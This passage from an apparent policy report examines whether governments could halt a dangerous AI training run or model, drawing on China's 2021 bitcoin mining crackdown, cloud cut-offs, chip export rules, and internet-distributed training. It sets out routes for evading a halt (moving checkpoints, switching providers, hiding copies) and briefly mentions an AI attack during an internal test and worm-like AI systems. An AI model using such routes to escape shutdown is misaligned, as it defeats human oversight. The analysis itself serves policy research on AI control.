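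Provincial officials treated this as an instruction. Four days later Inner Mongolia published draft penalties for miners and anyone who helped them, including industrial parks, data centers, telecoms companies and internet cafes. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that offenders could lose their business licenses and their access to the region's electricity market. By mid-June Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan had also announced crackdowns or partial bans. Yunnan targeted mines that bypassed the state grid by buying electricity directly from power stations, though some news sites, relying on a fake notice, had first reported broader measures there.

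Sichuan's miners ran on hydropower and had hoped officials would spare them. But the province's Energy Bureau had already called in the state-owned power companies and asked how many mines they supplied, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. The Sichuan branch of State Grid, the national electric utility, reported 26 companies as likely miners. On Friday, June 18, provincial officials ordered all 26 to close by Sunday.

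The order, which CoinDesk translated, required electricity companies to check the rest of their customers, immediately cut off any mine they found, and report the results by June 25. Local governments also had to search their own areas. The provincial planning commission monitored electricity use to verify the closures and reported daily. Officials based the order on Liu's meeting and a routine meeting of the provincial government, and cited no statute.

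Mining in China fell almost immediately. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. By Saturday, three of the five largest pools had lost between 10% and 22% of their computing power, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). Industry analysts estimated that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week in June.

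Sichuan carried out the order in two days, but 28 days had passed since Liu's meeting, and the power companies had spent part of that time identifying their customers. The 26 companies were also the easiest to find because they had registered with the government and set up in approved industrial zones. Smaller mines bought electricity privately from small power plants, so the State Grid couldn't detect them.

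Eleven agencies jointly issued detailed national rules only on September 24, after most of the known mines had closed. According to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021), the notice bans new mines and orders existing ones to be phased out, with higher electricity prices in the meantime. It also bars power producers from supplying mines through the grid or a private line, and specifically mentions small hydropower companies.

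Beijing also put pressure on local officials, some of whom had welcomed the business. The September notice made the ban on new mines part of how the central government assesses their performance on saving energy. In November the Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former provincial official in Jiangxi, for supporting mining companies and taking bribes, among other violations.

### How much computing stopped

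According to the best-known figures, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's hashrate peaked at 75.5% in September 2019 and was already falling before the ban.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | About 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

The world's total mining power fell by 38% in June 2021. Rauchs (2021) notes in *Geographic shift* that this roughly matches China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. The total is hard to fake because analysts calculate it from how quickly the whole network solves its puzzles, so the fall shows that a large number of machines did stop.

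The global hash rate, a measure of the computing power used for mining, fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27. It regained 20% over July and August as miners restarted their machines abroad, and by December 21 it had reached 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. By February 2022 it had set a record of 248 EH/s. The United States gained the most mining. Kazakhstan more than doubled its share by August, but then suffered power shortages and a week-long internet shutdown, and its government began to pursue unregistered miners. The ban removed most mining from China but reduced the world's mining for only about six months.

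### The mines that stayed

The numbers for China are less certain. Cambridge gets them from a few large pools, which use miners' internet addresses to report totals by location. Miners can hide their location with a virtual private network or another relay. The data showed implausibly large shares for Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining.

The pools reported almost no mining in China in July and August 2021, and then 30.5 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concludes that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign relays at first and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. A distant relay costs a miner money because the slow connection makes some solutions arrive too late to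 earn a reward.

Mining in China probably never fell to zero, and part of its apparent comeback was a change in how miners hid. The June fall in the world total still limits how many miners could have kept going. If China had 46% of the world's mining when the crackdown began and nothing changed elsewhere, a 38% fall would leave about a sixth of Chinese mining still running. The actual fraction could be higher or lower, since some miners had already left by June and miners in other countries were expanding.

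Hidden miners used electricity that grid companies didn't detect or didn't question. Some ran small, scattered sites on off-grid power. In October 2021 investigators in Zhejiang and Jiangsu provinces found hundreds of miners using electricity at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Others posed as data-storage or research companies. Shanghai responded in June 2022 by requiring data-center operators to check their sites for mining, including mining by customers, and to sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

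More than five years after the ban, China is still the third-largest mining country. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates its share of global hashrate at 12.2% in June 2026, or about 115 EH/s. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells mining services and bases its estimates on pool data, machine sales and the software miners install. These sources may detect some miners who hide their location, but Luxor doesn't publish a margin of error.

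Luxor estimates that Chinese mining fell by about a fifth from late 2025, roughly twice as fast as the world total. Philpot attributes the decline in China to enforcement in Xinjiang, although a low Bitcoin price was also pushing miners everywhere to switch off older machines. Even so, 115 EH/s is probably more than China's entire legal industry produced in April 2021, when its 46% share of the world total would have been about 90 EH/s at most. Today's machines make many more guesses for the same electricity, so the hidden mines probably use much less power than the legal ones did.

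The government is still trying to stop mining. In February 2026, eight agencies issued a new notice on virtual currencies. Liao, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* that officials must still find and close existing mines, and that new ones remain banned.

### Would the same method stop an AI cluster?

A large AI training run would be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine. Mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so an owner can split a thousand of them among fifty sheds and lose almost no output. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results over very fast links, so spreading them out usually slows the work. A frontier run therefore tends to stay in a few large buildings, and any electricity supplier would notice how much power they use.

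Governments would also have far fewer owners to deal with in an AI emergency. Chinese officials had to search whole provinces for miners, many of them small and anonymous. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, and governments know who they are and usually where they are located.

Electricity use shows that a building is full of computers, but not what they are computing. This was manageable in 2021 because a Bitcoin machine can do almost nothing except mine, so an inspector who found racks of them in a supposed data center knew what they were for. But an AI chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted chatbot. To stop one model and keep other AI services running, a government's inspectors would need access to the developer's software and records.

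Moving is also easier for an AI developer than it was for the miners, who had to ship their machines abroad and find someone with spare electricity to host them. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* quotes an industry insider in Sichuan as saying that "the exit window is closing". An AI developer can leave its chips behind and send only a checkpoint, but it still has to find a large enough cluster elsewhere. A single copy of a finished model would be as easy to hide as a small mine.

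A hidden miner earns coins from the first day and can sell them without revealing where the machine is, whereas a hidden training run earns nothing until the model is finished. A company that then sells access to the model has to find customers, which makes it easier to trace, but a group that wants to use the model for an attack wouldn't need any. A developer that expects a very valuable model may also accept much greater risks to finish it than a miner would for a few coins a month.

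The Chinese government also had little to lose by shutting down mining, which it regarded as a waste of electricity that contributed little to the economy. In contrast, it wants AI to grow. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that even the September notice instructed officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data. According to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it's for real)*, new data centers were meant to make up for the provinces' lost mining revenue. An order to shut those data centers would hurt companies that the government has spent years supporting, and local officials would have much stronger reasons to argue or delay.

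The most important difference between banning mining and shutting down a dangerous AI model is how much a government can miss and still succeed. Closing 80% of the mines saves roughly 80% of the electricity, so the ban has mostly worked. But if officials shut down 80% of the copies of a model that can attack power grids, the remaining copies can still attack. Judged by the standard needed for a dangerous model, the mining ban failed, because a large part of the industry survived underground and the rest started again abroad. The ban is better evidence that a state can close its large, registered sites within days, which might be enough to interrupt a training run that can't be moved elsewhere.

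### China's legal powers over AI services

China now has written rules for suspending an AI service, so officials wouldn't have to rely on the minutes of a meeting. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the main text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, with six other agencies in 2023. Under Article 21, if no other law sets a penalty for a violation, officials can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

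Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service. Article 20 lets the regulator tell other organisations, such as network operators, to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. These measures could cut off most users in China but would leave the model running abroad.

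The measures have a large gap as a tool for an emergency halt. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. That exemption would cover an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, as well as a training run for an unreleased model.

Broader laws might fill the gap. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets a government dealing with a public-security emergency control the buildings, equipment and electricity supply in a particular area. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in an area during a major public-security emergency, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Neither power was written for AI. But officials closed the mining industry on the authority of two meetings, so they would probably not wait long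 for a clearer law before acting against a dangerous AI system. Chinese courts also rarely block the central government on national security.

Chinese regulators have mostly acted against small or unlawful AI services. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. It did not say how many it had suspended. There is no publicly known Chinese order to halt a training run, or to withdraw a leading model because it was dangerous.

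The closest thing to a coordinated pause by China's largest AI companies came during the national university entrance exams that month. The Guardian reported that several popular chatbots, including those of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, stopped answering questions about photographs of test papers. The rest of each service stayed online. Users saw messages saying that the pause was to keep the exams fair. No government order has been published, so it is unclear whether officials required the pause or the companies agreed to it among themselves.

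## Cloud providers and compute hosted abroad

Chinese officials could close cryptocurrency mines in 2021 because the machines were in China. A government that wants to stop computing in another country usually needs help from a company that does business in both places. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off an oil refiner in India after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, then restored its services about two days later. The refiner lost email and office software, but Microsoft also rents out AI chips and could suspend a customer's access to them in much the same way.

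### How Nayara Energy lost its email

The refiner, Nayara Energy, owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, and is part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, in a new round of measures over Russia's war in Ukraine. Microsoft cut off its services on July 28, according to ThePrint. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its own data.

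EU sanctions of this kind normally freeze a company's assets and forbid anyone under EU jurisdiction to supply it with money or economic resources. They bind companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for the business they do there. Microsoft is American, and Nayara was buying its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, so it is doubtful that the sanctions required the cut-off. No authority is publicly known to have ordered it. According to Bizz Buzz, Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and argued that they did not apply under Indian or American law. But Microsoft has a large business in Europe, and a company in that position may choose to lose one customer rather than test how far the sanctions reach.

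Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice on the petition on July 28. Meanwhile, Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email, according to Outlook Business's *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025) reports that Microsoft restored all the services just before the hearing on July 30. The court then had little reason to decide what EU sanctions required of Microsoft in India. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) nevertheless presents the restoration as a court victory, and Nayara credited the judges.

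The refinery did scale back its operations, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners wanting to end their contracts, rather than to the loss of software.

Microsoft took ten days to act on the sanctions against Nayara, and service resumed about two days after Nayara sued in India. A two-day cut-off would only briefly delay a developer's training run. If the Indian court had ordered Microsoft to keep serving Nayara while European officials insisted on the cut-off, Microsoft would have had to defy one of them.

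### What a provider can see and do

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. A provider would secure the models it hosts, keep records, verify what its customers tell regulators, and restrict access for customers that break the rules. Their examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

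How well a provider could do this depends on what it can learn about a workload.

| Question | What the provider can use | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Contracts, payments and company records | Shell companies and resellers |
| How many chips, and for how long? | Billing records | A job split between accounts or providers |
| Is it training or inference? | Power draw and traffic between chips | Deliberate disguise, or a job that mixes the two |
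| Which model is it, and what can it do? | Little without the customer's code and data | Everything depends on the customer's cooperation |

From the second row, a provider can estimate how much computing a job has used. If a customer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, each chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, and a training job might reach 40% of that:

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

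That is about the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours and has to estimate only the 40%. But the result would be the same whether the model forecasts the weather or writes attack code.

Telling training from inference is getting harder. In training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while power use during inference tends to follow users' daily activity. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and the chips that generate those attempts are running inference. Heim and colleagues also say that making this classification hard to evade is an unsolved problem.

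Confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is processing it, might eventually let customers prove details of a workload without revealing the rest. But a customer that used it without proving anything would leave the provider with even less to inspect.

A provider can stop a workload without understanding it, by suspending the account, blocking its network traffic or switching off the machines. Cloud contracts usually allow suspension for legal or security reasons. The provider can then check the chips' power draw to confirm that they are idle, which makes verification much easier at that site.

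The provider can also lock the customer's storage, so a suspension can cut a developer off from its checkpoints, just as Nayara lost access to its data. A power cut usually leaves the developer with its checkpoints. Locking the storage works only if the developer has no copy elsewhere, so the provider would have to do it without warning.

### Rules on knowing the customer

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Banks have long had similar "know-your-customer" duties. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used enough computing power to train a frontier model, because the danger might also arise in the US. The department is not known to have finished the rule, and President Trump rescinded the AI order that called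 for the reports.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26, 2026. It would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help when providers are honest, but a provider that makes most of its money from one suspicious customer has good reason not to report it.

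The Commerce Department went much further on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the best AI chips in other countries, which they could apparently still do even though the department had restricted exports of those chips to China since 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced chips.

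The rule requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that rents a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Splitting the work between linked sites doesn't avoid the requirement. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For example, a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia needs American permission if it starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company.

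The rule brings back customer checks by requiring chip suppliers to find out whether a foreign data center checks who owns its customers. If the data center can't or won't say, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027, or face limits on future chips.

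The rule has two weaknesses as a way to stop a dangerous model. It depends on where the customer is headquartered rather than on what the model can do, so a British company could train a dangerous model in Malaysia without triggering it. The threshold is also high for inference. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model, so a Chinese company could run more than 40 copies without reaching the threshold.

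A court might also strike down the rule, because it conflicts with the bureau's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law because it assumed it needed one. The rule is still written in terms of "transfers", but no one transfers a chip when an existing data center takes on a Chinese customer. The government would presumably answer that it has always controlled what buyers use American technology for. The bureau claims that its 2023 rules already covered some of this renting.

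The Remote Access Security Act, the law the bureau had asked for, would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access that could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). That test is tied more directly to the danger. The House passed the bill, which then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

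The Remote Access Security Act will lapse on January 3 if the Senate doesn't pass it, and Congress may run out of time. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act was not among those named.

### Where the world's AI chips are

Most AI computing power is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted around 75% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers in March 2025, and China around 15%. The research organisation Epoch AI has since used customs and production records to estimate where chips went. In *Geopolitics of AI*, it estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for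 all other countries.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large cloud companies, so a government could reach the companies running most of the relevant machines with a few phone calls.

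These figures miss some smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. By Epoch AI's informal estimate, frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so switching off a cloud provider's whole region would mostly stop work that raised no concern.

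### Which chips a government can reach

For any government, AI chips fall into three groups: those on its territory, those its companies own abroad, and all others. The table shows these groups for the United States. The times are rough estimates for a case in which officials already know which machines to stop.

| Chips | Share of AI computing power | Legal route | Time to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
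| In the United States | About 72% | An order under the Defense Production Act, or under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) if the customer is foreign | Hours to days, followed by a court case |
| Abroad, American-owned | Part of the 18% outside the United States and China | An IEEPA order to the American owner, or the November rule if the customer is Chinese | Hours to days if the host country agrees, perhaps months if it resists |
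| Abroad, foreign-owned | The rest, including nearly all of China's 10% | A request to the host government, sanctions, or a refusal of new chips | Days if the host is willing and prepared, otherwise months or never |

Even in the United States, no law clearly lets officials order a cloud provider to cut off an American customer because its model is dangerous. Officials would have to stretch the Defense Production Act to justify such an order, and the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover a company that only rents out chips. A provider could voluntarily suspend the customer under its contract, which may be the fastest option.

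A contested order over chips that American companies own abroad could be slow to take effect, as a dispute about email shows. In December 2013, US investigators obtained a warrant for messages that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to comply, and the case reached the Supreme Court before Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. Officials could use the law to get a foreign customer's records, but not to stop the customer's computing job.

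The United States has some influence even over foreign-owned chips, because its export rules can still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. The Commerce Department has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule should expect consequences such as import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such records would help officials find a site quickly. But the threat of losing future chips would not stop the ones already running, and officials may not know which buildings hold smuggled chips.

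Most governments are in a much weaker position. Nearly all of the world's AI chips, for example, are outside Britain and belong to non-British companies. But Nayara's case shows that European measures can affect what an American company does in India if the company has enough business in Europe. A British or European government could put similar pressure on Amazon or Microsoft over a data center in Virginia, though the company might refuse if the US government objected.

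### An American data center in the Gulf

An American cloud company might own 20,000 H100 chips at a site near Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and rent all of them to one customer whose training run has 40 days left. The US government's options would depend on who the customer is.

A Chinese customer would be using about 27 times the November rule's threshold, so the cloud company would need a license, which the US government could refuse. If the company had been serving the customer before the rule took effect, it could continue until February 17, and the model might be finished by then.

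If the customer were an Emirati company with no Chinese ties, that part of the rule would not apply. A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to the UAE, except between preapproved companies. The Commerce Department could use this provision to hold back new chips, but not to make anyone switch off the 20,000 already there.

The president could instead declare an emergency under IEEPA and forbid the American company from serving the customer. The customer and the threat would both be foreign, as that law requires. Issuing the order might take a day if officials had a draft ready, and perhaps a week if they didn't. If a separate Emirati subsidiary runs the site, its lawyers could argue that the order doesn't bind it, since many American sanctions cover foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. The American parent company could still act itself.

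Carrying out the order could take only minutes. A large cloud company usually manages all its sites with the same software, so an engineer in Seattle can suspend an account in Abu Dhabi without asking anyone there. The provider could then confirm from the power draw that the chips had stopped.

The UAE might object to an American order that shuts down an Emirati company's work on Emirati soil. Its courts could tell the subsidiary to restore the service, as Nayara asked a court in Delhi to do, and its police, unlike American officials, can enter the building. Local staff could also disconnect the machines from the parent company's network and try to restart them. They would need the checkpoint and would have to replace the software that assigns jobs and manages storage, which would probably take days at least.

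With the UAE's cooperation, none of this would matter, and local officials could cut the power if the software command failed. An advance agreement on who may request a halt and what evidence they must show could save more time than a new American statute.

### When the developer owns the data center

Some developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centers, so there is no outside provider that a government could order to cut them off. SpaceX, the company behind the Grok models, owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI calls the world's largest AI data center. Heim and colleagues argue that such companies should not escape the rules by calling their computing internal. But each company would then have to report on itself and carry out orders against itself. If it refused, officials would have to cut its electricity or network connection, or enter the building.

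Close business ties between a provider and a developer could cause a milder version of this problem. Amazon, for example, is a large investor in Anthropic and would lose money by cutting it off. Yet Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to the White House, so a financial stake doesn't always keep a provider silent.

### Moving the job after a cut-off

Large cloud companies operate in many regions, and customers often keep copies of their data in at least two so that a fire or flood can't destroy everything. If a government closes one data center, the customer can restart the job in another region as soon as the provider has enough free chips there. The provider can prevent this by suspending the customer's account in every region. An order should therefore name the customer and all its affiliates rather than a building.

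A global suspension still leaves other providers. A developer might use 60,000 chips at one company and 40,000 at another. If the first company cuts it off with 30 days of training left, the developer could move the job to the remaining chips and finish in about 45 days, assuming that training speed is proportional to the number of chips:

$$30 \text{ days} \times \frac{60{,}000}{40{,}000} = 45 \text{ days}$$

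The second group of chips was probably serving customers, who would lose access or get slower answers after the move. If the two providers use different chips, such as Nvidia's and Google's, engineers might also need weeks to adapt the training software. But a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may well accept the disruption and delay, so officials would have to reach both providers at the same time.

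A developer that had only one provider would have to find a new one. Few cloud companies have 10,000 advanced chips idle, and warning the five largest would cover most of the companies that might. The developer could then try smaller cloud companies or a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues think such a scheme needs many countries to adopt it. Finding a provider for a finished model is much easier, because hardly any would think a customer renting a dozen or so chips was worth investigating.

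## Distributed training and copies that have spread

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access only to machines that the provider runs. When hundreds of volunteers train a model on their own computers, or thousands of people have downloaded a finished model, no company controls all the machines and no government has authority over all their owners.

Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't always make it hard to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that split a run among their data centers from communities that pool their computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company might split a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need more than 800 megawatts on average, about three times as much as the Texas data center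 beside the wind farm. Officials could hardly overlook sites that large, and the company's own engineers could stop the run at all of them. Training over the internet is harder to stop because the computers belong to many people, often in different countries.

### Three runs over the internet

The largest such run on record may be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who described it in March in *Covenant-72B*, called it the largest so far in both model size and computing power. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval and leave at any time. Based on the published batch sizes and number of training steps, no more than about 25 participants contributed to each update on average, so a distributed run can involve only a small group of people who own expensive servers.

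Pluralis-8B, a smaller model, ran mostly on gaming graphics cards. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, 330 contributors' machines trained it over 40 days. The run continued throughout, although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a data center with H100 chips would have.

The table estimates each run's computing power with a standard rule of six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. It compares the results with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

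| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | About 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to about 25 at a time on average | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | About 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines in total | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | About 1/19,000 |

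Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023, scored 65.6% in the same comparison. Training over the internet can therefore produce a fairly large working model, though it is about three years behind the most advanced models.

### Why slow connections hold these runs back

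In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different text and calculates how the weights should change. All the groups combine their changes before the next step. Chips in a data center can exchange tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits, or 7.5 megabytes, per second.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If each change takes 32 bits and every participant has to send and receive a full set, one exchange takes about eight days:

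$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 7 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take roughly 5,000 years.

Participants can avoid most of this delay by communicating less often, with each one training its own copy of the model for a while and then sharing only the total change. In tests of DiLoCo, a method introduced in 2023, participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Participants can also send less data each time by sharing only the largest changes and rounding them off. Those training Covenant-72B took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each exchange more than 146-fold. Together these measures cut communication about 4,400-fold, which would reduce the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a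 little over one year.

Distributed training wastes computing power because copies of the model that train separately diverge. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that trend held, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a data center would to produce the same model.

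In training Pluralis-8B, by contrast, each machine held only one of seven consecutive pieces of the model and passed its intermediate results to a machine holding the next piece. This lets people with small graphics cards help train a model that none of them could store. The method also becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines must send each other but quadruples the calculations, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

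Slow connections matter much less in the later stage of training, when a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because the machines generating the attempts rarely need to communicate with one another. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, a published model that another developer had already trained. But Prime Intellect ran the larger INTELLECT-3 project in a centralized setting, which suggests that a data center is still easier for a company that can get one.

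### Could distributed training catch up?

Epoch AI concludes that training a frontier model over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that nobody is likely to gather enough chips to do it this decade. The computing power of the largest internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, or around the middle of 2031.

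The trends may not last, because each further increase needs more people to contribute expensive hardware. Epoch AI estimates that today's largest networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, based on comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin mining. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, had enough capacity for a training run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days. That is about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B used, and twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Bitcoin miners have invested about $30 billion in equipment, which would pay for a gigawatt AI data center capable of a run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. The 3,000-fold figure assumes that contributing to AI training could become as profitable as mining Bitcoin, which nobody has yet shown.

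Some observers are less worried about what distributed training means for governments. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* emphasizes that the chips need to communicate constantly. The scale required is another reason to worry less. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center can perform about $3 \times 10^{20}$ useful training operations per second. If a good gaming card managed $5 \times 10^{13}$, matching one such data center would take six million cards. A project that has to recruit millions of people can't be secret, so a government would have months to decide whether to act.

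That argument is convincing for a training run at the frontier, but a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match Grok 4 after about six years at the slow end and less than two at the fast end, even if networks that train over the internet stopped growing. These figures assume that the improvements work as well over slow connections, which may be too generous. But a project that needs only a few dozen servers doesn't have to recruit in public, and officials could no longer learn much about who could build a dangerous model from the size of the largest data centers.

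### Who could stop an internet run?

Today's training runs over the internet still depend on a few organizations that a government could approach. Pluralis Research operated a program, the Authorizer, that admitted each machine and assigned it a piece of the model, and it also hosted the services that saved checkpoints and monitored progress. In Covenant-72B, participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator chose which updates to use. Cloudflare would have been an obvious first company for United States officials to approach if they had wanted to stop that run.

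Closing those services would probably interrupt a run but might not end it. Avraham and colleagues write that training can run on just the machines that do it and those that feed them data, and that the additional services make coordination, trust and monitoring easier. The software used to train Pluralis-8B and coordinate its training is public, so participants who wanted to continue could in principle set up replacement services.

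Removing participants one by one would work badly, because these systems are designed to keep training when machines drop out. In tests with a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange, and that it recovered fully once the system dropped the missing ones. If 300 equal machines had 40 days of work left and American officials switched off the 120 in the United States, the other 180 could finish in about 67 days. Other governments would have nearly a month longer to act, but the model would still be finished if none of them did.

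Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic that resembles distributed training, or that intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. He accepts that a competent group might evade the traffic checks. Intelligence work seems more promising against a private group, since even 25 participants have to find and trust one another, and any of them could reveal the project.

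### Models that anyone can download

Stopping a model that its developer has already published is much harder. Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. A government can order a website to stop offering the weights, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them, and nobody has a complete list of the computers that hold them.

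Existing copies of open models also make action against private models less effective. Taking Claude Fable 5 offline in June did not affect the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. An open model can also become more dangerous after its release, because its users can train it further. INTELLECT-2 was made this way from QwQ-32B for harmless reasons, but users can also train a model to remove its safeguards.

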